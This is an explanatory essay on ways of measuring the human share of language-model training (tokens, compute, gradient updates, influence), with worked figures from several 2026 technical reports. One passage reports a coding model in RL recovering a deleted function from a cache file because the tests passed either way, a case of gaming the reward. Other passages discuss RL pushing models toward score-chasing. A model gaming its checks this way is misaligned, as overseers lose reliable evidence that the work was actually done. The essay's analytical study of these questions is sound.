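# Counting tokens, compute or influence when measuring the human share of AI training

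## What the human share of training is, and why the total matters

A large language model learns to produce text and code from an enormous body of examples, most of which people wrote. Developers now also train it on text that earlier models wrote and on its own attempts at tasks. The *human share* of a model's training is the fraction of some stated total that comes from human-written material. That total can be the amount of text, computation, or effect on the finished model, and the three can give very different fractions for the same model.

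Two models from 2026 show how the human share of training depends on what is counted. Microsoft added no model-written text to the first and longest stage of its model's training and tried to filter out what was already on the web, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from another developer's finished base model and put 85% of Composer 2.5's compute (the arithmetic that training takes) into the training that followed, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. These facts are compatible, even though the first suggests that training is still almost wholly human and the second that human text is now only a preliminary. Microsoft's statement is about text, while Cursor's is about computation, and part of Cursor's 85% went on further prediction of ordinary code.

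### The stages of training

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The largest models have a trillion or more. Training changes these numbers through *gradient updates*. In each update, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out whether to raise or lower each parameter to improve the model's score on that batch, and adjusts all of them slightly. Every stage of training uses these updates, but the stages differ in who produced the examples and what counts as an improvement.

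In *pretraining*, the first stage, the batch holds web pages, books, academic papers and code, cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The update makes that token more probable in that context, whether or not what the author wrote is true. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches a model so much. A model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs some representation of a man's motives to continue a story in which he secretly wants the job his friend has applied for. People wrote most of this material, though recent web pages include text from AI systems, and some developers deliberately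 add *synthetic tokens*, which are written by a model.

*Mid-training* uses the same objective and kind of update as pretraining, but it is shorter, and developers choose the data more carefully and often use longer documents. Microsoft AI drew all of its mid-training data from the pretraining corpus, so the same people had written the text and only the proportions changed. A company that starts from another developer's model can do much the same thing, which is then called continued pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a run for Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5, using mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then in sequences of up to 256,000. The model after pretraining and mid-training is the *base model*. It can continue almost any document, but nobody has yet trained it to act as an assistant.

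In *supervised fine-tuning*, the examples are requests with good answers, and the update again makes the given tokens more probable. In the early days of assistant training, only people could supply good answers. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that models took over much of this work once systems of about GPT-4's quality could do it reliably. A developer can also use its own models as the source. Microsoft AI, for example, trained several specialist models and then fine-tuned a single model to imitate the answers they produced.

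*Reinforcement learning* (RL) gives the model a task and no answer to copy. In Composer 2's case the task is a request about a codebase, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. One such attempt is a *rollout*. A scoring procedure then gives the rollout a reward, which for Composer 2 depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows good engineering practice. The system collects a group of rollouts for the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

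Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and Aᵢ is the *advantage*. The update moves the parameters in the direction Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ), where π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the tokens it produced in rollout i. Developers use various methods to keep the steps small and stable. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and the others each have an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollout more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is one reason developers keep needing harder tasks.

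If the advantage is set to 1 and a human document replaces the rollout, the expression becomes the pretraining update. So *imitation learning* and learning from outcomes use nearly the same update, with two differences. Imitation learning takes a sequence from outside the model and makes it more likely regardless of what it leads to, while in learning from outcomes the model writes the sequence itself and the result determines whether it becomes more or less likely.

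People still contribute at this point, because they wrote the codebase and usually the tests. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the whole pipeline in chess, which makes it possible to see who contributes what. Their models first learn to predict the moves of human games from the website Lichess. They are then fine-tuned on lines of play that a pretrained model generated, arranged to look like a player thinking through the options. In the RL stage, the models attempt chess puzzles and receive a reward of 1 only if every move matches the known solution. Human games are all of the data in the first stage and none of it in the other two, but both later stages build on what the model learned from those games.

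### The formula and its three weights

Every version of the human share fits one formula:

share = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The index i runs over the items of training, which may be tokens, documents, batches or entire stages. Each item has a number hᵢ between 0 and 1 for how human it is, and a weight wᵢ for how much it counts towards the total.

People can disagree about what value of h to give a text. An essay by a person gets 1 and a story that a model made up gets 0. Text that a model has rephrased has human content and machine wording, so any value in between has to be justified. A rollout normally gets 0, even if a person wrote the problem and the test that graded it. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, considers a company that fine-tunes its model on reasoning that a rival's model learned to produce through RL. This is imitation in form, but he would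 count it as RL because he wants to know where the capability came from. His rule wouldn't help someone measure how much model-written text is entering training, since the text is model-written whether the training counts as imitation or RL.

The larger disagreements come from how w is defined. When counting tokens, wᵢ is the number of tokens in the item. When counting compute, it is the number of arithmetic operations or chip-hours spent on the item, and counting gradient updates is similar. When measuring influence, wᵢ is how much a stated behavior of the finished model would differ if developers had left the item out. An influence share therefore applies to a particular behavior, and the same model can have many influence shares.

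An invented example shows how widely the results can differ. A model has only two training stages, pretraining on human text (h = 1) and RL on its own rollouts (h = 0), and scores 60 points on a test of long coding tasks. Each stage's influence is the number of points the model would lose without it.

| What the weight counts | Pretraining | RL | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 trillion | 2 trillion | 91% |
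| Compute, in chip-hours | 60 million | 40 million | 60% |
| Influence on a geography quiz | 80 points | 1 point | 99% |
| Influence on long coding tasks | 60 points | 50 points | 55% |

RL gets more weight when measured by compute than by tokens because the model has to generate each rollout before it can learn from it. In the last row, the two losses add up to 110 points, though the model had only 60 points to lose. If we divide 60 by 110, it is far from clear what the result is a percentage of.

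### Why people want the number

Most people who care about the ratio do so because they expect the two ways of learning to produce different kinds of system.

A model trained to imitate people should inherit human patterns, including bad ones. Byrnes cites the 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says had pretraining and fine-tuning but no RL. It behaved very badly, in a recognizably human way. He argues that RL reinforces whatever raises the score, and so pushes models towards a ruthlessness that few people have. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model has learned to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. An outsider can then predict a good deal about the system by asking what sort of person would act as it does. They accept that this doesn't hold for a network that learns chess or Go from a random start through RL alone,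 because it has no human characters to draw on.

Outcome training can also produce strategies that no person wrote down. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found ways of playing that human experts later adopted. The examples from today's language models are more modest. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that during training the model had to rebuild features that had been deleted from a codebase, and in one case it recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file. Any experienced programmer knows that trick, but the outcome reward gave the model a reason to use it instead of doing the work, since the tests passed either way.

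A falling human share can therefore look like a warning sign. If imitation keeps a model within the range of human behavior, and developers are putting more and more of the training elsewhere, then at some point that range may stop being a good guide to what the model will do. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about their own theory. They expect a massive increase in later training to make models less like their base models and to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any human-like character. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* ties the change to compute. It cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, and says that RL in the story starts to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes that of pretraining.

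The human share can fall in two ways. Developers can replace human text with model-written text that the next model then imitates, or they can replace imitation with training on outcomes. Only the second departs from imitation learning, so a falling human share is not enough to show such a departure. A pretraining corpus that was half rephrased web pages might have a much lower human share than Microsoft's, depending on the value of h, but its model would still be learning to predict text that repeats what people wrote.

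A high human share is not much comfort either. Byrnes believes that imitation gives language models far more of their abilities than RL does, but that RL's comparatively small contribution has already caused obvious score-chasing problems. He calls that a bad sign for models trained with more RL. If he is right on both counts, such problems can appear while the human share is still close to 100%.

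*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case that the human share will fall. Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used or soon will use up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data by definition lacks new theorems and technologies. They conclude that agents will have to learn from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will eventually "dwarf" the amount of human data. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more. If each proof counts equally, the human share is about 0.1%. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material, because people who judge ideas in advance will underrate good ones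 they don't appreciate. They still see human input and experience as overlapping, since a dog learns only from experience and people are a large part of that experience.

Their argument shifts between two measures. The remark about dwarfing human data concerns the amount of data, while their sketch of the field's history plots the proportion of total effort and computation that goes to RL. Neither measures how much of a finished model's behavior comes from experience, and people who stress the pretrained model base their case on that question. Byrnes allows that RL might take half of a model's training compute, but he estimates, roughly and on theoretical grounds, that it could still supply only about 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. Marks and colleagues report that their character-based account did not seem to them to predict assistants' behavior any worse during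 2025, a year in which developers greatly expanded the later stages of training. This is their impression from working with the models every day, and they say it could change.

The choice of total cannot be settled by definition, because it depends on three questions of fact and method. The first is whether a small share of the data can decide how a model behaves. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that it can, since a model's goals and habits of reasoning may take very little information to specify and still matter far more than millions of stored facts. The second is whether RL adds behavior that the base model lacked or mostly selects from what pretraining supplied. Shen and colleagues point out that developers should put more of their compute into pretraining if RL mostly selects, and more into RL if it can discover new behavior. The third is whether influence can be divided into shares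 when a behavior needs both stages, as in the last row of the table, which is doubtful.

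## The case for counting tokens

Developers can count tokens without settling whether a little data can decide behavior or what RL adds. They already know how many tokens come from each source, because a training program needs a list of datasets and a sampling rate for each. Nobody has to retrain a model or estimate anything, and two people who start from the same records will get the same total.

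Some developers publish enough of these records for outsiders to do the calculation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the technical report on a 550-billion-parameter model released in June 2026, charts the pretraining mix. NVIDIA labels two kinds of data as synthetic: model-written versions of web text, which make up 32.7% of the first phase of pretraining, and examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning, which make up 14.7%. The two add up to 47.4% of the first phase and 43.3% of the second. The first phase covers about three quarters of the 20 trillion tokens, so the synthetic share of the whole is 0.75 × 47.4% + 0.25 × 43.3%, or about 46%.

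That calculation works because tokens add up. The shares of two phases combine into the share of the whole run, and the shares of two datasets combine the same way when a third party trains on both. About 70% of the pretraining tokens in Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's published datasets. If that part had the same composition as Nemotron 3 Ultra's mix, it alone would make 0.70 × 46%, or about 32%, of Motif 3's tokens synthetic. The estimate is rough because Motif filtered the data and chose its own proportions, but no other measure supports even a rough estimate for one company's model based on another's.

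Shares also allow comparisons between models of very different sizes, although each developer cuts text into tokens in its own way. Motif Technologies estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion in any of the other schemes it tested. Such a difference leaves the human share unchanged only if it is the same for human and synthetic text. An extreme example is a corpus with equal bytes of human-written Chinese and model-written mathematics. Motif's scheme averages 3.51 bytes per token for the Chinese and 4.55 for the mathematics, which gives a human share of 56%. The scheme of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, averages 4.13 and 3.54, which gives 46%. The effect will be much smaller in most real corpora, and a developer could remove it by counting bytes.

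### Trinity Large

Trinity Large is a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI, and its pretraining is one of the largest documented uses of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens that the data company DatologyAI prepared for the model. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion of these tokens synthetically: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. The synthetic share is 40% if calculated from the 8 trillion figure, or 41.5% if calculated from the sum of the three components, 8.3 trillion.

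Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. The mix had three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, and the developers kept that ratio when they drew the 17 trillion. If they also drew at random within each phase, the synthetic share is still 41.5%, or about 7.1 trillion tokens. Without that assumption, the share could range from 31% if the 3 trillion tokens left out were all synthetic (5.3 / 17) to 49% if none of them were (8.3 / 17).

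A second assumption is that everything DatologyAI generated went into the mix. Sirovatka and colleagues give the amount generated, which may differ from the amount used. In its own account of the project, DatologyAI states that the 20-trillion-token dataset combined the 8 trillion synthetic tokens with 12 trillion tokens of curated web text, so the company can't have discarded much of what it generated.

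An earlier account, Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, puts the synthetic share of the same dataset at 50%, with 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion from the web. The company published it while Trinity Large was still training. The difference could come from rounding, a late change to the mix, or a different line between cleaned and synthetic text. The 40% figure is more credible because two later accounts agree on it and one of them breaks it down. Still, the people who built the dataset have published two figures ten percentage points apart, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

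### Unique tokens and tokens used

Developers rarely show a model every document exactly once. They repeat the sources they value and use only part of the rest, so a corpus has one composition on disk and another in training. Microsoft AI published both for MAI-Base-1, the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1. These are four of its seven source families, with the totals for all seven:

| Source | Unique tokens | Share of unique | Tokens used | Share of used | Average passes |
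|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 25% | 16.4 trillion | 55% | 2.22 |
| Math | 0.3 trillion | 1% | 1.6 trillion | 5% | 5.28 |
| Web text | 8.1 trillion | 28% | 4.5 trillion | 15% | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 28% | 0.5 trillion | 2% | 0.06 |
| All sources | 29.2 trillion | 100% | 30.0 trillion | 100% | 1.03 |

The two totals are almost equal, but the composition changed considerably. Code rose from a quarter of what Microsoft collected to more than half of what the model trained on. Mid-training then used another 3.55 trillion tokens without adding any new text.

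Microsoft kept synthetic text out of this corpus, so its human share is about the same whether we count unique tokens or tokens used. In a mixed corpus, the two counts can give very different results. If models had written all of the code in the table, the human share would be 75% of unique tokens but 45% of tokens used. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on a mixed corpus. The model card (NVIDIA, 2026) lists datasets totaling 14.8 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA pretrained the model on about 20 trillion, so it must have used some of the text more than once.

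If the question is about training, the number of tokens used, including repeats, is the better measure, because the model's parameters change each time it trains on a document. A count of unique tokens shows how much human writing a developer had to find. Neither count allows for the diminishing value of repetition. Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, says in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that repeats start to do harm at about four passes for ordinary models and about two for models that send each token through only part of the network. MAI-Base-1 is the second kind of model, yet Microsoft let some datasets repeat up to eight times, so developers don't agree on the limit.

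Whether a document counts as "unique" also depends on how similar two documents can be before one counts as a copy. Microsoft uses a similarity threshold to delete near-duplicates, then removes some of the documents that mean nearly the same thing, such as independent solutions to a standard programming exercise. If a developer rephrases one article ten times, the result is ten unique documents when compared by wording, but arguably only one when compared by content.

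### Scoring rephrased text

Tramel gives a two-sentence example of rephrasing. In the source text, California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar power. The rephrased text keeps the state, year and total but gives the solar share as close to 20%. DatologyAI rephrased web pages on a huge scale, turning some into questions and answers, making others more like teaching material, and condensing others.

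The 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text are about a third of Trinity Large's mix, so the value of h they receive matters more than anything else in the calculation. The mix has 11.7 trillion tokens that are not synthetic. With those scored as human and the synthetic code and multilingual text scored as 0, the results are:

| h for rephrased web text | Calculation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
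| 0 | 11.7 / 20 | 59% |
| 0.5 | (11.7 + 3.25) / 20 | 75% |
| 1 | (11.7 + 6.5) / 20 | 91% |

The range is wider than this. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, DatologyAI made the multilingual text and the code in a similar way, by reworking existing material. Anyone who counts the rephrased web text as human should probably count these as human too, which would make Trinity Large's human share 100%. The same published numbers can therefore be used to call four tenths of the training text synthetic or to call all of it human.

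The value should depend on the question being asked. If the question is whether a model's knowledge comes from people, there are good grounds for a value near 1. The value should be near 0 if the question is whether the model learned to write as people do, because a machine picked the words it learned to predict. A value of 0.5 is only a compromise, and nobody has made a measurement that supports it.

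Token counts also mislead if rephrasing changes the length of a text. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* says Trinity's synthetic data was meant to fit the information in web text into fewer tokens. A page condensed to half its length counts half as much, even though it contains the same facts.

Other kinds of synthetic text draw much less on a human source. Tramel describes a method in which a model reads a scientific passage and writes a question inspired by it, and a model then answers the question without seeing the passage. The passage might explain a type of chemical reaction, while the question asks for the product of one particular reaction. The topic came from a person, but the reasoning and the answer came from a model, so a value of h near 0 is easy to defend. Translating a working program from one programming language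 to another falls between this and rephrasing. The label "synthetic" covers all of them. Tramel puts the synthetic share of Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, at about 40%, the same as Trinity Large's. But he presents the Phi series as an attempt to construct knowledge from scratch, whereas most of Trinity's synthetic tokens repackage web pages.

Even the label of human or synthetic is sometimes uncertain. One table in NVIDIA's model card lists 427.9 billion tokens of code that the company extracted, with a language model's help, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another table lists the same number of tokens as synthetic code that a model called phi-4 produced from Common Crawl. These are almost certainly the same tokens. They make up 2.1% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's mix, so counting them as synthetic raises the synthetic share from about 46% to over 48%. Microsoft AI avoided this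 problem when cleaning its own data by allowing a language model to keep or remove passages of the original but not to add any words.

### Model-written text that nobody labelled

All of these calculations treat ordinary web text as human, which was close to true until late 2022. The largest recent check is Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). Pew ran a detector called Open Pangram on nearly 500,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2021 and July 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). About 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample showed strong signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over a third did.

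An independent study's estimate was close to the higher figure. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford sampled English-language websites each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end, about 35% of newly published sites were wholly or partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

For a training corpus, the share of all pages is usually the better guide, because developers train on web text accumulated over years. NVIDIA's English crawl data, for example, run from 2013 to early 2025. If models wrote a tenth of Trinity Large's 11.7 trillion web tokens, its human share would fall from 59% to 53%, with rephrased text scored as 0. The choice of how to score rephrased text changes the human share more than this, but the effect of model-written pages will grow as newer pages make up more of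 each crawl.

The detectors behind these estimates make two kinds of error, and the observed share q can be corrected for both:

true share = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the fraction of human pages the detector flags by mistake, and m is the fraction of AI pages it misses. Pages from before ChatGPT give a good estimate of f, because almost every flag on them must be a mistake. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of such pages, while a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, flagged very few. If q is 10%, f is 1% and the detector misses no AI pages, the true AI share is about 9%. If it misses one AI page in five, the true share is about 11%. Errors of this size therefore make little difference to the estimate for the web as a whole.

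False alarms from AI detectors matter a good deal for the sources developers value most. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of .com pages in 2026, 4.6% of .org pages, and only around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The detector had already flagged 0.57% of .edu pages and 0.41% of .gov pages in 2021, so roughly half of the 2026 figure for these sites may be false alarms.

A detector that wrongly flags more human text would add several points to any estimate of the AI share. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes a study in which the firm Graphite ran a detector called Surfer on articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer judged no more than half of it to be human. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT, so it would label about 4% of a wholly human corpus as AI-generated.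 It missed only 0.6% of AI articles, but the miss rate is probably higher in practice, because Graphite generated the AI articles for the test itself, and text that comes from other models or that a person has edited may be harder to detect.

None of these studies measures the human share of pretraining tokens. They count pages, so a long report counts as much as a short product description, and they cover only English prose. More than half of the tokens used to pretrain MAI-Base-1 were code, some of it written as late as June 2025, when many programmers already worked with AI assistants. Developers also filter their crawls heavily, which could raise or lower the share of AI text. A published human share for pretraining is best read as an upper limit, with the true share a few percentage points lower for older crawls and possibly lower still for recent ones.

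### Whether rollouts count

Published token counts nearly always stop at the end of pretraining or mid-training. NVIDIA, for example, gives sizes for many of Nemotron 3 Ultra's synthetic pretraining datasets but lists the size of many synthetic post-training datasets as undisclosed. Leaving out RL rollouts treats them as if they weren't part of training, which is hard to defend if the total is supposed to cover all of training.

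If the count includes tokens generated by the model, it must specify which ones. Suppose a developer sets 500,000 tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each, with 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model then generates 160 billion tokens. If all 16 attempts get the same reward on 40% of the tasks, every advantage on those tasks is zero, and only the remaining 96 billion tokens change the parameters. The developer may also discard rollouts that arrive too late, after the model has been updated.

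Counting only the tokens used in updates is more consistent, since nobody counts web pages that a developer downloaded and then filtered out, and a rollout that produced no update also went unused. A workable rule for every stage is to count a token each time an update directly raises or lowers its probability. In pretraining, this rule gives the number of tokens used, including repeats. In RL, it excludes the files and error messages that a coding agent reads during a task, many of them human-written, because the update directly changes the probability only of tokens the model produced.

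The rule still counts tokens from failed attempts the same as tokens from successful ones, even though they have opposite effects on the model. If one attempt in four succeeds and all attempts are equally long, three quarters of the counted rollout tokens are text the model is learning not to write.

The choice of rule makes little difference to the human share at this scale. With 20 trillion tokens of human pretraining text, the human share is 99.2% if all generated tokens are counted and 99.5% if only those used in updates are counted. Even when counting all generated tokens, the developer would need 125 times as many rollouts to bring the share down to 50%. Anyone who counts tokens will therefore conclude that RL is a minor part of training unless the number of rollouts is enormous, regardless of how much compute RL uses or how it changes the model.

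### Equal weight for every token

The main objection is that a token count gives the same weight to a cookie notice, a line of a proof and the decisive step in a successful rollout, though nobody believes a model learns equally from all three. Legal data make up 0.1% of the second phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining. But when NVIDIA added its new legal datasets to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, that model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. The 0.1% figure is correct, but it doesn't measure effects like this.

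Defenders of token counts can reply that any other set of weights needs a theory of what matters, and that such theories are much less secure than the count. One alternative is to weight text by how fast a model learns from it. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes the rephrasing method that Trinity's synthetic web data builds on, and reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data. If each of Trinity's 8.3 trillion synthetic tokens counted 7.7 times, the synthetic share would rise from 41.5% to 85%. But that factor is a best case measured against open web text, whereas the rest of Trinity's mix was carefully selected. The weight of a synthetic token would also have to vary with what else is in the mix. In experiments that Tramel cites, purely synthetic data was no better than ordinary web text, but a blend with one third rephrased text made training several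 times faster.

Microsoft AI had the same difficulty with human text. To choose a mix, its researchers had to decide how much coding, science and general knowledge should each matter, because improving one could make another worse. They then trained several thousand small models to estimate what each source contributed. In an earlier generation of models, a mix with extra science and engineering text did better at small scale on a held-out science test than a mix with extra code. At larger scale, the code-heavy mix overtook it halfway through a 20-trillion-token run. The researchers suspect the cause was two sources with good but repetitive content, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. If they are right, these sources helped a small model a lot and a large one much less late in training. Any weight based on usefulness would have had to change with the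 size of the model and during the run.

Weighting all tokens equally is also an assumption about what matters, and probably a false one. The advantage of equal weights is that readers can see the assumption and undo it. If a developer lists each source with its unique tokens, tokens used and the method behind any synthetic text, readers can choose their own values of h and w, whereas a single percentage has those choices built in.

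## The case for counting compute and gradient updates

RL accounts for very little of a token count, but generating rollouts can take a great deal of compute, much of which produces tokens that never enter an update. Measuring shares of training by compute counts all of this work.

The best argument for counting compute is that it shows where a developer applies optimization. Chips are scarce, so a developer that moves some of them from pretraining to RL gives up some pretraining. The split reflects its judgment of what will improve the model most. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes such a move. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New ways of training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute,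 and it took about a hundredth as much additional compute. Developers expanded post-training, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5. A count of pretraining tokens alone would have missed the growth in post-training.

Regulators rely on compute too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute usefully combines a model's size and the number of training examples in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission needs only the total, so its reasoning supports counting compute but not necessarily dividing it into human and other parts.

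Outsiders can sometimes check a compute figure. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's parameters. If the two estimates for the same run differ widely, at least one is wrong.

### Operations

Let N be the number of *active parameters*, the ones a model uses for any one token. Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that Cursor turned into Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N in all. To learn from the token, it then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which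 takes about 4N more. Pretraining on D tokens therefore costs about

C = 6ND

operations, or 192 billion per token for a model like Kimi K2.5.

RL has an extra term, because the training text doesn't exist until the model writes it. If the model generates G tokens and the developer trains on U of them, the cost is about

C = 2NG + 6NU

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, 9 trillion of them written by people. In RL, the model generates 12 trillion tokens, of which 3 trillion are used in gradient updates. In units of N trillion operations, pretraining takes 6 × 10 = 60, and human text accounts for 54 of that. RL takes 2 × 12 = 24 for generation and 6 × 3 = 18 for updates, or 42 in total.

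| What the weight counts | Human part | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 9 trillion | 10 trillion | 90% |
| All tokens trained on | 9 trillion | 13 trillion | 69% |
| Operations | 54 units | 102 units | 53% |
| Chip-hours, if RL uses chips half as efficiently | 54 units | 144 units | 38% |

The gap between 69% and 53% comes entirely from generation. Without the 24 units used to write rollouts, the operations share is 54 / 78, or 69%. So anyone who prefers operations to a full count of trained tokens has to believe that generating text is part of training. A good reason to believe this is that RL works by trying things, and nobody can tell beforehand which of the 12 trillion tokens will be worth learning from.

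These formulas are approximations, and they probably understate the compute used in RL more than in pretraining. They omit attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so leaving it out matters little for a web page but much more for Composer 2.5, whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The formulas also omit the compute needed to process the files that a coding agent reads.

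### Chip-hours

The last row of the table depends on *utilization*, the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that a run achieves. To estimate what several companies had spent, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The midpoints of those ranges are 25% and 12.5%, which differ by a factor of two.

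The factor could easily be larger. The appendix to the same article has a range of 1% to 10% for RL, and the middle of that range would lower the human share in the example to 22%. None of these values comes from measuring the runs in question.

RL uses chips inefficiently because a model writes its tokens one after another, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. Attempts also finish at different times, which can leave chips idle. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) compared two ways to organize the work. One generates a batch of attempts with a fixed version of the model and then trains on that batch. The other generates attempts continuously and sends each new version of the model to the generating chips as soon as it is ready. Both reached about the same final performance, but continuous generation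 needed much less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

A developer who adopts the better schedule therefore raises the human share of its chip-hours, even if the model ends up much the same. That is appropriate when the question is about money, but it makes chip-hours a poor basis for comparing how two companies trained their models, since the difference may only reflect better engineering.

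Operation counts are less sensitive to engineering, but they give a 4-bit multiplication the same weight as a 16-bit one, although the 4-bit one uses far fewer hardware resources. Cursor ran Composer 2's continued pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic. In RL, it used a 4-bit format for part of the calculation so that the training chips would match the chips generating rollouts. Both counts also leave out the work done by ordinary processors. Each of Composer 2's rollouts ran in its own virtual machine, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of them in a single cluster.

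### Gradient updates

Updates are the only events that change the model, so counting them seems the most direct measure. It is also the easiest to distort, because developers choose how many tokens go into each update.

In the example, pretraining with batches of 20 million tokens takes 500,000 updates. A tenth of each batch is model-written, so 450,000 of the updates count as human. With RL batches of 6 million tokens, the 3 trillion RL tokens take another 500,000 updates, and the human share is 45%. With RL batches of 60 million, the tokens and operations are the same, but there are only 50,000 RL updates and the human share is 82%.

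Both batch sizes are plausible. Khatri and colleagues normally use batches of 768 rollouts, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Such a batch contains about 6 million tokens if rollouts average 8,000 tokens, and 60 million if a coding agent's rollouts are ten times as long. Developers can also make several updates from one round of generation. In one setup, Khatri and colleagues collected rollouts for 384 problems and split them across eight updates.

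Discarded rollouts widen the gap between the two measures. In the example, 9 trillion of the generated tokens account for 18 of the 102 units of computation but never enter an update.

Updates also differ in size. The simplest form of update is

θ_new = θ_old − ηg

where θ stands for the parameters, g is the gradient computed from the batch, and η is the *learning rate*, which sets how far the parameters move. Two updates count equally even if one of them moves the parameters a hundred times as far. There is some evidence that RL updates are small. After every RL step, Cursor sent only the changes in Composer 2's parameters to the chips generating rollouts, and the changes compressed to a handful of gigabytes. The whole model would take about a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

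Weighting each update by the distance it moves the parameters would account for the learning rate, but distance is a bad guide to behavior, since changes in some directions affect a model's answers far more than others. A plain count of updates is useful for following one run with a fixed batch size, but it shouldn't be used to measure how human a model's training was.

### From DeepSeek-R1-Zero to Composer 2.5

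Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. The few public figures put the share used after base-model training at under 4% in January 2025 and 85% in May 2026, though they don't all measure the same thing.

The low figure is for R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. That percentage implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining, so they apparently compared chip-hours rather than operations. If RL performed half as many operations per chip-hour as pretraining, it took less than 2% as many operations in total.

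Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites a much higher estimate for R1, which DeepSeek released alongside R1-Zero. The estimate is 6 × 10²³ operations for RL, about 20% of pretraining. This is very hard to believe given DeepSeek's hours. R1 took roughly 80 hours on the same 512 chips, bringing the total for both models to about 142,000 chip-hours. Even at the top speed that Denain and Wu use for 16-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed only 5 × 10²³ operations in that time. At a realistic utilization of 5% to 20%, the RL for both models comes to between 1% and 3% of pretraining.

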